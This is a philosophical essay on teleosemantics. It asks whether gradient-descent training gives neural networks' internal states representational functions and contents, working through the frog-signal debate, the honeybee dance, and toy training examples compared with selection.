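# Teleosemantics and whether gradient descent gives neural networks representational functions

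## What it is for a state to represent, and how networks are trained

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how one thing comes to represent another. On these theories, a state represents something because of its function, or the function of the mechanism that makes or uses it, and a thing's function depends on its history. Philosophers developed the theories to explain representation in animals, whose histories include natural selection and learning. Artificial neural networks have a history of training, and in the 2020s a number of philosophers asked whether that history could make a network's internal states represent things.

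An image classifier is a network that receives a picture and outputs a label. Suppose one of its internal units becomes active when the picture shows a dog. Is the unit's activity about dogs? If a badly lit horse also activates it, has the network made a mistake, or have we only learned that the unit responds to some horses too?

Machine-learning researchers can usually work without an answer. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that researchers mostly use the word "representation" for any internal encoding of data that a model can use, and in that sense the dog unit is plainly part of one. Philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong.

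### Content and the possibility of error

The content of a state is what the state is about. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a thought about dinner whose content is that each person needs 150 grams of pasta. This content gives the thought a correctness condition, which is that the thought is correct if each person does need that much pasta and incorrect otherwise. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, pictures the condition as a line dividing all the ways the world could be into those that would make the representation true and those that would not. Desires and instructions also have contents, but we call them satisfied or unsatisfied instead of true or false. A state misrepresents when things are not as it represents them.

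The unit's activity in response to the horse is a misrepresentation if its content is that there is a dog in the picture, but correct if its content is that there is a dog or a dimly lit horse. So we have to know what the state is about before we can say whether the network has erred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) makes the general point that explaining how error is possible and explaining what determines content are the same task.

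Many philosophers treat the capacity for error as a mark of representation. Fred Dretske argued in 1988, in a remark Egan quotes in *How to Think about Mental Content*, that only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong" has anything like meaning when it gets them right. The requirement has since appeared in work on artificial networks, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes it among the conditions on an internal representation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) treats it as a test that a theory of content has to pass, not as one of the things that fix content. That seems right, since we can know that a state can be wrong without knowing what it is wrong about.

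Smoke shows why a reliable connection is not enough to pass the test. In a forest without people, smoke means fire, and a ranger can learn about the fire by seeing the smoke. But smoke is never false. If a plume turns out to come from a hot spring, it did not mean fire on that occasion, and the ranger made the mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts a patient's spots with a sentence. The spots mean measles only if she has measles, whereas "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing even when she is well. Philosophers call a state that reliably goes with some condition an indicator of that condition. The dog unit is at least an indicator, but whether it is more like the spots or the sentence remains open.

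If a state represents whatever causes it, it can never misrepresent. Suppose dogs activate a unit in a network, and horses in dim light occasionally do too. The unit's content would then be "dog or horse in dim light", so its response to a horse would be correct rather than a mistake. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this difficulty in the 1980s, named it "the disjunction problem".

Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, argues against one obvious repair, which is to identify a state's content with whatever the state correlates with most strongly. A state in an animal's brain may correlate loosely with predators and much more tightly with a pattern of shadow on the retina, although the predator is the better candidate for what the state represents. The objection is even stronger for a network. In an ordinary classifier, the pixels completely determine whether the unit is active,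 so its activity correlates perfectly with one enormous set of pixel patterns. Under the strongest-correlation rule, the activity would represent membership of that set and could never be wrong.

Or one could count only the causes that operate in good conditions, with decent light and a clear view. Fodor objected to this too, asking why the content should then be "dog" rather than "dog in decent light". Even if the state means "dog" in decent light, we still need an explanation of why it also means that in the dark.

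Fodor proposed that horses set off the state only because dogs do, while dogs would set it off whether or not horses did. Shea objects that Fodor never explained where this one-way dependence comes from, so it may rest on the content it was meant to explain.

Another approach is to look at the state's effects. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, often do this by altering a unit's activity and seeing how the output changes. Raising the dog unit's activity, for example, might make the label "dog" more likely. This is useful evidence about the unit's role. But the unit pushes the network towards "dog" in the same way whether the network is shown the horse or a spaniel, so describing the unit's effects doesn't distinguish the error from the success. Teleosemantics uses functions to make that distinction.

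### Functions and the teleosemantic idea

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Most people would say that hearts are for pumping and that the noise is a by-product. The selected-effect account of functions explains this difference by history. A selected-effect function is an effect that items of a type had in the past and that explains why items of that type exist or persist now. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and breed. The noise always accompanied the pumping but did not help those animals survive.

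Karen Neander gave a stricter version for the parts of organisms in 1991. She defined a part's function as what parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and that caused natural selection to favour the genes responsible for the part (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

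Robert Cummins had proposed a different notion of function in 1975. A causal-role function is what an item contributes now to some capacity of the system it belongs to, whatever its history. The function is therefore relative to the capacity that someone wants to explain. The heart contributes pumping to the circulation of blood and noise to a doctor's ability to detect a faulty valve with a stethoscope, and the causal-role account gives no reason to rank one contribution above the other.

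Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, accepts that this notion is illuminating but denies that it captures purpose. Clouds have the causal-role function of making rain in the water cycle, but they have no purpose. Her other objection, which matters more for representation, is that Cummins's account requires an item with the function of pumping to be capable of pumping. Yet a heart too diseased to pump still has that function, which is why we call it diseased. A selected-effect function remains when the ability is lost, because past selection fixed it. Some defenders of causal-role functions reply that biology can do without a notion of malfunction, and others that malfunction is just statistically unusual performance.

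The second reply has trouble with functions that items hardly ever perform. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, as Papineau notes, but fertilising eggs is still their function. An item can fail most of the time and keep its function, provided the rare successes explain why such items exist. For these authors, the claim that a heart is supposed to pump describes its past and involves no moral or practical "ought".

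According to teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on its selected-effect function, or on the functions of the mechanisms that produce and use it. Those functions depend on which past effects of such states and mechanisms explain why they are there now. The state's content is the condition that must hold for those effects to come about as they did in the past. If the state occurs when that condition doesn't hold, it misrepresents.

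Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each proposed a theory of this kind in 1984. Dretske, whose earlier work had relied on correlation, added functions to it in 1986 and developed the result in a 1988 book. The theories differ over which function counts and how it picks out a condition. The wording above is closer to Millikan and Papineau; Dretske's version starts from what a state has the function of indicating. All of the theories have similar implications for the dog unit. *If* the unit is there because its response to dogs was useful, then its function is to respond to dogs, and responding to a horse is an error, however often it happens.

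The idea is natural to try on artificial systems for two reasons. First, the relevant history need not be biological evolution. Papineau discussed learning in 1984, and Dretske discussed conditioning in 1986. Second, teleosemantic theories aim to explain how a state can have content without anyone interpreting it. An engineer who writes "dog detector" beside the unit gives it a meaning, just as the people who use the sign "%" give that sign its meaning. But if the engineer's thoughts also got their content from an interpreter, and that interpreter's thoughts from another, the explanation would never end.

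### How training changes a network

A neural network is in effect a very long formula, computed in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. It multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple operation, such as setting negative totals to zero. It then passes the new numbers to the next layer, which does the same. The values that the network computes from a particular input are called its activations. Training changes the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards.

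The dog unit's response to a picture is an activation, which lasts only until the next picture arrives. Its tendency to respond to dogs lies in the weights. So the activation might have content, but training acts on the weights. Likewise, a frog's visual signals last only a moment, and evolution worked on the machinery that produces them.

Training usually starts from random weights and needs a loss function, a formula that scores the network's output, with lower scores for better outputs. For a classifier the score depends on how much probability the network gave to the label that a person attached to the picture. Gradient descent then changes every weight by the rule

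w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here w is one weight, L is the loss, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. The Greek letter η (eta) stands for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The rule moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

A network with a single weight illustrates the rule. Its output is w times the input, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and a target. With an input of 2, a target of 6 and a starting weight of 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The rate of change ∂L/∂w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising the weight would lower the loss. With η at 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, which gives an output of 3.6 and a loss of 5.76. Repeating the step brings the weight towards 3, where the loss is zero.

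Real networks have millions or billions of weights. Each training step uses a sample of the data, which is why the procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates all the rates of change by starting at the loss and working backwards through the layers. The change to the weights feeding the dog unit therefore depends on what the later layers do with the unit's activity, as well as on the pictures and labels. Dogs are not part of the rule itself, and they affect training only because people photographed them and labelled the photographs "dog".

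Language models are trained in several stages, the first of which is pretraining. In this stage, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 1.6 when p is 0.2.

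Post-training covers all later training. Some of it uses demonstrations of good answers, with the same next-token loss. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. This requires a score for what the system did, but not a model answer to copy. The usual update is still gradient descent, with the negative of the estimated expected reward as the loss. For a language model, the action is the text it produces. The reward may come from human preferences, typically through a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would choose, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

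### The question in three parts

The question of whether the dog unit is about dogs now divides into smaller questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on the next.

An item has a selected-effect function only if it is there because of what items like it did. Gradient descent adjusts numbers within a single network and does not breed from the better networks in a population, so it is not obvious that it produces such functions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) describes the view that it does as influential. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that language models have serious and neglected trouble meeting the requirement for selected-effect functions.

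*Which functions does training give?* The dog unit might be for detecting dogs, predicting which pictures human labellers call dogs, or merely lowering the loss. Its function might also come from something other than training. *Doing without etiological functions* bases the functions of a system's parts on the purposes for which people design, deploy and use the system.

*What contents do those functions determine?* Someone could accept that pretraining gives a language model's states real functions and still hold that the states are about patterns in text, not about things in the world such as dogs. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* comes close to this view. It concludes that the states of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards what people believe.

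## How functions fix content in Millikan, Papineau and Neander

Philosophers who agree that functions determine content still disagree about which content a particular function determines. For more than thirty years, they have debated this using the example of a frog. When something small and dark moves across the frog's field of view, its visual system sends a signal to its motor system and its tongue shoots out. The object is usually a fly, but the frog also snaps at a pellet flicked past it. Philosophers disagree about whether the signal then misrepresents the pellet and, if so, as what.

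### One frog, three contents

Millikan's theory places every representation between a producer, the mechanism that makes it, and a consumer, the mechanism that uses it. Natural selection or learning must have shaped the two to work together. They can belong to different animals, as when one beaver senses danger and slaps the water with its tail, and the others dive for cover. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal, and the machinery that moves the head and tongue consumes it. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* defines the consumer in causal terms, as a system that takes the signal as input and has the function of doing something in response, which doesn't require the consumer to understand anything.

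Millikan works out a signal's content from the function of its consumer, which in the frog is the tongue-snapping machinery. Frogs have this machinery today because it fed their ancestors, which it did when the signal sent the tongue in a direction where there was food. Millikan calls this account of how the machinery succeeded in the past a Normal explanation (the capital marks a technical term), and the conditions it has to mention are Normal conditions. Normal conditions can be rare. Most sperm, for example, never meet an egg. The Normal condition that the frog's signal has to match is the presence of food, so its content is roughly "frog food here, now", and the signal is false when a pellet triggers it.

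Ancestral frogs also needed gravity and oxygen to feed, but nobody thinks the signal is about them. Several interpreters reply on Millikan's behalf that only conditions specific to the signal count, and oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs. Infected flies are a harder problem. Snapping at one did the ancestral frog no good, so perhaps the content is "uninfected frog food". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of matching such a specific condition only if the light reaching the eye carried information about infection, which it doesn't. I'm not sure this helps much, since the light doesn't separate food from pellets either. Millikan could say that most small dark moving things where frogs lived were food, but most of them were also uninfected.

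Papineau's account is similar but more careful about which benefit counts. If a representation R leads to behaviour B, and the consumer has some end E, then the content of R is the condition under which B brings about E. But the frog's snap serves a series of ends. It catches an insect, which fills the stomach, which puts nutrients in the blood, which helps the frog to breed. Each end would give the signal a different content.

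Papineau chooses between the candidate contents of the frog's signal by identifying the specific function of the prey-catching system, meaning the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. A heart that pumps well is performing its function even if the lungs have put no oxygen in the blood. Similarly, the prey-catching system has performed its function once the frog has caught an insect, even if the frog can't swallow it. So the signal represents a flying insect in a certain direction. Papineau had argued in 2003 that the signal's content was indeterminate between these candidates, but he changed his mind because of the idea of specific functions, which he took from Neander.

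On this theory, lucky success doesn't make a representation true. Suppose a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief about the stream did not perform its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

Neander starts from the producer instead. On her theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the visual system has the function of responding to, and the system responds to a thing when that thing causes it to change. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that ancestors had. Ancestral frogs' eyes were sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value, so the signal's content is "something small, dark and moving". The pellet fits that description, so the signal is correct even though the frog gets no food.

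Light on the retina also causes the signal, so Neander adds a clause to exclude it: selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the moving thing, and not the other way round. Her theory still allows for error. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay area deep in the brain, snap at an experimenter's hand and even at their own limbs. Papineau objects that the theory allows for too little error, since a healthy frog could never be wrong merely because it responded to a passing speck of mud. Neander accepts this because vision science usually explains how an animal represents the surface features of things before it addresses what those things are good for.

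Three test cases separate the theories. The verdicts in the last three columns follow from the contents.

| Theory | What settles the content | Content of the frog's signal | Pellet | Indigestible insect | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The condition that explains how the consumer fed ancestral frogs | Frog food is here now | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Papineau | The condition under which the snap achieves the prey-catching system's own end | A flying insect is in that direction | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
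| Neander | What the visual system has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving is there | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

### When several contents qualify

Fodor used the frog to argue that functions can't settle content at all. If all flies in the frog's surroundings were small, dark, moving things, and all such things were flies, then detecting one would have been exactly as useful as detecting the other. We could say that the visual system is for detecting flies or for detecting dark specks, and nothing in the frog's evolutionary history would favour either description.

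The problem remains without that unrealistic assumption. Selection favoured the frog's machinery because responding to dark specks led the frog to catch them, and catching them led to nutrition. Each step helps explain why the machinery spread, so the signal could be about either specks or food. Millikan, Papineau and Neander each have a principled way of choosing, but their principles give different answers, and further facts about frogs seem unlikely to settle which is right.

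One current reply is that the frog's signal has several contents, so we don't have to choose between them. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, divides the frog's success into eight steps, from the speck crossing its view to the digested insect that helps it survive and mate. Several conditions figure in these steps, and each gives the signal a content with its own standard of correctness. Together, these standards form what Bergman calls a "mosaic" of norms. When a pellet goes by, the signal meets the standard about specks but fails the one about insects. The two contents also explain different things, since the signal is better evidence of a speck, while the snap makes more sense if there is an insect.

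This seems to me the most sensible account of the frog, but it has two drawbacks. The image on the retina is also one of the eight steps, so it counts as a content too, and hardly anyone wants that. Bergman leaves open whether to accept this result or tighten the theory. Correctness also becomes a matter of degree, whereas most philosophers take truth to be all or nothing.

The reply still limits what a signal can mean, since the frog's history gives no basis for saying that its signal is about herons or the weather. If we applied the reply to a network, anyone who reported an error would have to say which standard the network's state had failed to meet.

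### How a new state can have a content

An image classifier given a new photograph will almost certainly compute a combination of activations it has never computed before. If functions come from what earlier items of the same type did, it is hard to see how the new state could have a function. The same problem arises for animals, and Millikan's answer relies on relational and derived functions. A mechanism has a relational function when its function is to produce something that stands in a certain relation to something else. A new item gets a derived function from the function of the mechanism that produced it.

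Millikan's favourite example is the honeybee's waggle dance. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and makes a straight run while waggling. The direction of the run relative to vertical corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and a longer run means a greater distance. Suppose one second of waggling corresponds to one kilometre, and a bee waggles for 1.3 seconds at 37 degrees to the right of vertical, a dance no bee has performed before.

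1. The dancing mechanism has a relational function. Ancestral dances differed from one another, but the ones that helped to feed the hive all stood in the same relation to the nectar. So the mechanism is for producing dances that stand in that relation to wherever the nectar is.
2. The bees that follow the dance have a matching mechanism. It is for flying in the direction and to the distance that correspond to the dance, whatever the dance happens to be.
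3. This morning's dance gets its function from these mechanisms. It is for sending bees 1.3 kilometres in a direction 37 degrees to the right of the sun, although no earlier dance did that.
4. The same relation gives the dance its content, which is that there is nectar at that place.

If the bee has misjudged the angle and the nectar is at 50 degrees, the dance still means 37 degrees, because the relation maps the dance's features to a place. There is no nectar at that place, so the dance is false. A representation can therefore be wrong the first time it occurs.

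In a network, the weights are analogous to the bee's dancing mechanism and the activations to its dances. If training has given the weights the function of producing activations that correspond in some regular way to what is in the picture, then those activations have derived functions and contents, even if they have never occurred before.

There has to be a regular correspondence, and it has to explain the past successes. Biologists have worked out the bee's rule, which uses two quantities. A single layer of a network may have thousands of activations, and many rules could fit every training example but differ on a new one. Bergman discusses a version of this problem that Manolo Martínez raised. A speck might fly too fast for any frog to catch. Several rules give the same result for all the catchable specks but differ on this one, and past success doesn't determine which is correct because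 no frog ever caught such a speck.

Bergman suggests allowing only natural similarities to past successes, which excludes artificial rules such as "insect until a certain date, pellet afterwards". Some restriction like this is reasonable, and many other philosophical theories need one too. It helps most when a new case falls between old ones, as a dance at 37 degrees falls between successful dances at 30 and 45. For an input very different from anything in training, several natural rules may still fit the past successes, and a network's state may then have no settled content.

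### Earlier layers as producers, later layers as consumers

The obvious way to apply the scheme to the dog unit is to treat the layers before it as the producer, the layers after it as the consumer, and the unit's activation as the state that passes between them. A layer can be both consumer and producer, since it takes in activations from the layers below and produces others for the layers above.

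In Papineau's example from human vision, one mechanism detects edges and another uses its output to represent whole objects. The detector's output represents edges because the second mechanism, its consumer, treats it in ways that suit the presence of edges. Rosa Cao objected to sender-receiver accounts of the brain on the grounds that most groups of neurons affect only other neurons and are cut off from action in the world. The middle layers of a neural network are in the same position. Papineau's answer is that producing a further representation can itself be a consumer's purpose, as it is for the second mechanism in his example, which doesn't itself move any muscles.

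If training does give the layers functions, the three theories differ about the dog unit much as they do about the frog. Suppose the unit responds strongly to a photograph of a plaster dog. On Neander's approach, the unit seems to represent a doglike look, because the earlier layers are sensitive to shapes and textures, in which case the response is correct. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, the content depends on what made the later layers succeed during training. If the presence of real dogs made them succeed, the response is an error.

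The number of uses a state has also affects what it represents. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red and makes them climb towards it. They climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Pietroski thought it absurd to say that the state represents the absence of snorf, since the kimu may never have seen one. Papineau replies that this is a natural reading if escape is the state's only use. If the state also helped the kimu to find apples and avoid blood, it could well represent redness, the condition that served all of these ends. By that reasoning, an early unit in a neural network that feeds hundreds of later ones should represent something close to a visible feature, whereas a unit that affects a single label might represent something more specific to that label.

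Peter Godfrey-Smith doubted that there is any fixed way to divide a brain into senders and receivers, since the same neuron's firing could count as a signal, as receiving one or as sending another. Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, replies that neuroscientists settle such questions by experiment. For example, they have disagreed about which of two brain areas sends signals to the other when a person sees a face. Some patients with damage to the supposed sender could still tell that they were looking at a face, which counted against the hypothesis that this area was the sender. Researchers can run much cleaner experiments of this kind on an artificial neural network, because they know its wiring completely. But a network can be divided into sender and receiver between any two layers, and in many designs values also skip layers. Artiga admits that the simple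 model of one sender and one receiver doesn't yet cover such complex systems.

Gradient descent changes the earlier and later layers together, which seems to create a circle. The producer's function is to help the consumer, but the consumer can perform its function only if the producer supplies the right states. If each must have a function before the other can get one, neither can get one.

Artiga uses a simple game from evolutionary theory to show why this isn't a problem. The world can be in one of two states, which only the sender sees. The sender has two signals that mean nothing yet, and the receiver can take one of two actions. Both players score a point when the action suits the state. Each player has four possible strategies, and two of the sixteen pairings succeed every time. The first signal goes with the first state in one of these pairings and with the second state in the other.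 When successful strategies spread through a population, one of these pairings can take over. The signals then have meanings, and the sender's and receiver's functions come from the same joint successes.

A two-weight network behaves in the same way. Its first weight, a, turns the input x into a middle value ax, and its second weight, b, turns this into the output abx. The network is trained to make its output equal its input. The rate of change of the loss with respect to a is 2(abx − x)bx, so the change to each weight depends on the other. With an input of 1, both weights at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes both weights to 0.575, and further steps bring them towards 1. If both start at −0.5, they go to −0.575 and then towards −1. Both trained networks output 1 when the input is 1, but the middle value is 1 in the first network and −1 in the second. In each network the two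 weights changed together, so neither was fixed before the other.

Joint training therefore doesn't prevent functions, but it makes it hard to say when they begin. Early in training there are few successes to explain anything, and the middle values presumably have no content at all. The division of labour between layers may also shift, as later layers adjust to changes in earlier ones. Some theorists of biological function count only recent selection, so they can say that an emu's wings are no longer for flying. The same rule would tie a trained network's functions to the later part of its training, after the division of labour had settled.

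### Whether the theory presupposes what it should explain

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, makes a more general objection to teleosemantics and four other approaches to the mind. Wu asks how a physical system that represents nothing first comes to represent something. A representation in this sense is directed at a target, the system uses it in ways that are sensitive to what it is about, and it can be wrong in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation.

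Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation, and objects to the role of downstream use rather than to the notion of function. In teleosemantics, a selected state is a representation only if a consumer also responds to it in the right way. According to Wu, such a consumer already uses the states as "guiding representations", so the theory would explain what a state represents only in a system that already represents things.

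Wu acknowledges that any theory has to take something for granted, but thinks that teleosemantics takes for granted what it is supposed to explain. That would be like explaining the first replicator by assuming replication, whereas geneticists could reasonably assume genes when explaining heredity.

I think the argument fails at the step about guiding representations. On Artiga's definition, a consumer only has to take the state as input and have the function of doing something in response. The receiver in the signalling game begins by responding to meaningless signals. The later layers of an untrained network take the earlier activations as inputs because engineers connected them that way, and nobody supposes that those layers are sensitive to content. A state can therefore be used downstream before it represents anything. Papineau made much the same point in 2016, when he argued that interpreting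 a state means acting on it, not having further thoughts about it.

Wu could answer that such simple use never amounts to sensitivity to content, however long selection or training goes on. Much then depends on what counts as failure under the third mark. If the system must be able to register the failure, the frog is excluded, because it will go on snapping at pellets. Teleosemanticists never meant to require that much. If the system only has to fail by the standard of its own functions, a history of joint success between producer and consumer is enough to supply that standard.

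Wu also suggests that large language models may have only "statistical encodings", states that compress regularities in the training data without being about anything further. As evidence, Wu notes that models often fail when the logic of a task requires a different answer from the one the usual statistical patterns favor. Wu offers this only as an illustration, and the tests date from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about current models. The tests also measure how well a system performs, but on a teleosemantic view a state with the right history can represent something even if it does so badly.

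## Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

The dog unit can be wrong about a plaster dog only if it has a function, and gradient descent doesn't look much like the kind of history that gives hearts theirs. A critic could argue as follows:

1. An item has a selected-effect function only if a process of selection explains why it is there.
2. Selection needs a number of different items, some of which last longer or leave more copies than others because of their effects.
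3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a single network, so it has no such items.
4. Therefore gradient descent gives the parts of a network no selected-effect functions.

Some philosophers who think training gives networks functions look for competing items inside the network, while others deny that functions require competing items. Both groups must also show that meeting their version of the requirement is sufficient for having a function, because the premises state only what is necessary. This is difficult because rocks, gas leaks and rivers are possible counterexamples.

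### Copying and sorting

In 2001, David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn defined selection as "repeated cycles of replication, variation and environmental interaction" in which the interaction makes some items replicate more than others. They meant the definition to cover the immune system and learned behaviour as well as evolution. When a virus enters the body, for example, the cells that make a matching antibody multiply faster than the rest.

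Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, asks whether learning fits this definition. Papineau had said that it does, and that learned beliefs can get functions this way. Kingsbury first relaxes the definition, because "replication" suggests a near-perfect copy and evolution needs only some inheritance. An item B descends from an item A only if they share some properties, A causes B to exist, and B would lack some of those properties if A had lacked them. These conditions are not sufficient, since the food someone ate last week gave them the energy to find this week's food but isn't its ancestor.

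Kingsbury insists on some kind of copying because of cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks survive the waves longer than soft ones, so after a few centuries most of the rocks left are hard. But nobody thinks their hardness is *for* surviving the waves. Kingsbury calls this process sorting and holds that it gives nothing a function. If rocks passed on their hardness to offspring, that hardness could have a function.

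By this standard, a pigeon that learns to peck a button for food probably undergoes selection. It starts with many behaviours, and the pecks multiply because they bring food. A gardener who learns by trial and error how to grow tomatoes is a more doubtful case. We could treat each hypothesis about soil and seeds as the descendant of an earlier one, but the hypothesis the gardener finally believes survives without leaving descendants. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France may never have had rival hypotheses to select from.

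Papineau's example was a child who says "blue" and whose parents smile when the thing she is naming is blue. Kingsbury replies that infants sort things by colour long before they can speak, and that children learn words without this kind of feedback. That may be right about children, but a classifier trained on labelled pictures is closer to Papineau's imagined child than any real child is, because it gets a correction for every picture.

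Gradient descent does fairly well on Kingsbury's test of copying. Each step turns one set of weights into another that is almost the same. The earlier set helps to cause the later one, and if the earlier values had been different, the later ones would have been too. But every set of weights has exactly one successor, so none can have more successors than another. Gradient descent therefore fails the definition even in its relaxed form.

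### A population inside the network

Justin Garson drops the requirement of copying. On his generalised selected-effects theory, a trait's function is an effect that helped such traits multiply or last longer compared with others in the same population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would let neural selection count as selection. A growing nervous system makes more connections than it keeps, and activity helps determine which ones survive, but the survivors don't have to produce copies of themselves.

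This seems to include rocks again, because hard rocks last longer than soft ones. Garson answers that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of survival. Connections in a nervous system compete, but one rock's survival doesn't affect another's.

The weights of a network also affect one another, but they aren't a good candidate for the population. A network normally keeps all its weights throughout training, so no weight outlasts another. The values of the weights aren't a good candidate either, since each step replaces most of them.

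Circuits are more promising because a circuit, a group of weights that together carry out some operation, can fade even if all its weights remain. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed this in small networks that learned clock arithmetic. On a clock with 59 hours, for example, 50 plus 20 is 11. The networks solve such sums by placing the numbers around circles. There are 29 possible circles, each with the numbers in a different order. The random starting weights contain a faint trace of every circle. By the end of training, three to five circles are usually strong and the rest have shrunk to almost nothing.

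The circles also depend on one another. When the researchers removed all the circles but one, the network could no longer do the sums. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. The researchers also fitted equations to the circles' growth and found that some pairs seemed to help each other while others competed. Networks that had more numbers available to represent each hour kept more circles. In these respects, the circles look like a population in Garson's sense.

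But the survivors weren't obviously better at arithmetic than the others. The circles are mathematically equivalent ways of doing the same job, and many of the survivors started out stronger. The stronger a circle's trace in the starting weights, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. When the researchers made one trace much stronger than the others by hand, that circle survived nearly every time. Circles that shrank least in the first few steps also tended to survive. Ding and colleagues describe initial strength as a kind of fitness, but it is weak evidence of how useful a circle is.

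So luck largely explains which circles a network has, but not why it still has any. The researchers used weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a circle will fade unless its contribution to correct answers keeps strengthening it. That contribution explains why the circle persists, which is the kind of explanation a function requires, even if the circle got its start by luck. Similarly, a gene may be common on an island because the first few arrivals happened to carry it, and still have a function there because it helps their descendants survive.

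Clock arithmetic is unusual because researchers can list all the possible circles before training begins. Nobody can write such a list for an image classifier, so it's hard to say which population the dog unit would belong to.

Kingsbury gives a reason for caution about deriving a circuit's function from the functions of its individual weights. If parts from several old machines fell together by accident and the result happened to open cans, the blade would still be for cutting and the handle for turning, but the whole thing wouldn't be for opening cans. A circuit is less accidental, since training adjusted its weights together according to how the whole network performed. Still, its function would have to come from that joint history rather than from adding up the functions of its weights.

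### An example with two weights

A very small model shows what gradient descent has in common with selection and what it lacks. Suppose the model has to decide whether a picture should get the label "dog". One input is 1 if the picture contains a dog and 0 if it doesn't, and the other input is 1 if there is grass. The output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where w₁ is the weight on dogs and w₂ is the weight on grass. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each weight then changes by 0.1 × (target − output) × its own input. Both weights start at 0.

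| Picture | Inputs (dog, grass) | Target | Output | Weights after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Dog indoors | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | (0.19, 0.1) |
| Empty lawn | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | (0.19, 0.09) |

At first the grass weight rises as much as the dog weight, because grass happened to be there when the answer was "dog". The indoor dog then raises the dog weight alone, and the empty lawn lowers the grass weight. If training keeps going through the same three pictures, the grass weight climbs to about 0.2 by the fifth round and then falls towards 0, while the dog weight approaches 1.

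Suppose we draw pairs of weights at random and keep the best. We draw (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6), (0.2, −0.5) and (−0.3, 0.4). Over the three pictures, the total loss is 0.03 for the first pair, 0.31 for the second and more than 1 for each of the others, so we keep (0.9, 0.2). This looks much more like selection than gradient descent does, because there are several candidates and we keep one because it performed better than the rest. But the grass weight of 0.2 raises the pair's loss, which would have been only 0.01 with a grass weight of 0. We kept the 0.2 because it came with a good dog weight.

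Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* applies here. He described a toy in which balls fall through a series of sieves and only the smallest, which are all green, reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* being small, because size is what gets them through. A selected-effect function depends on selection *for* an effect. For example, hearts both thump and pump, but pumping is their function because evolution favoured them for it.

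When we kept the best pair, there was selection of a grass weight of 0.2, but not selection for anything that weight did. Gradient descent changes each weight according to its own effect on the loss, so a harmful weight can't remain for long just because it came with a useful one, provided the features they respond to appear separately in the training pictures. In this respect, gradient descent separates useful effects from accompaniments better than selection among rivals does, even though it has no rivals to choose between.

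Gradient descent still has by-products. If the model were trained only on pictures of dogs on grass, both weights would settle at 0.5, and an empty lawn would get an output of 0.5. Each weight would have that value because of its effect on the outputs for those pictures. The response to the lawn would be a side effect that never affected training, like the thumping of the heart. Similarly, a change that improves a large network's answers to some pictures can also alter its answers to pictures that were not in its training data.

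Training can also leave some weights unchanged. Suppose a third input is 0 in every picture. Its weight can't affect the output, so without weight decay it keeps its random initial value. That value lasts longer than any other in the model *because* the weight has no effect.

### Clearer cases of selection

Other methods of finding a good network are easier to call selection, most clearly evolutionary search. A program creates many networks with different weights, scores them, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. This fully meets Hull's definition, and if artificial systems can have selected-effect functions at all, these networks should have them.

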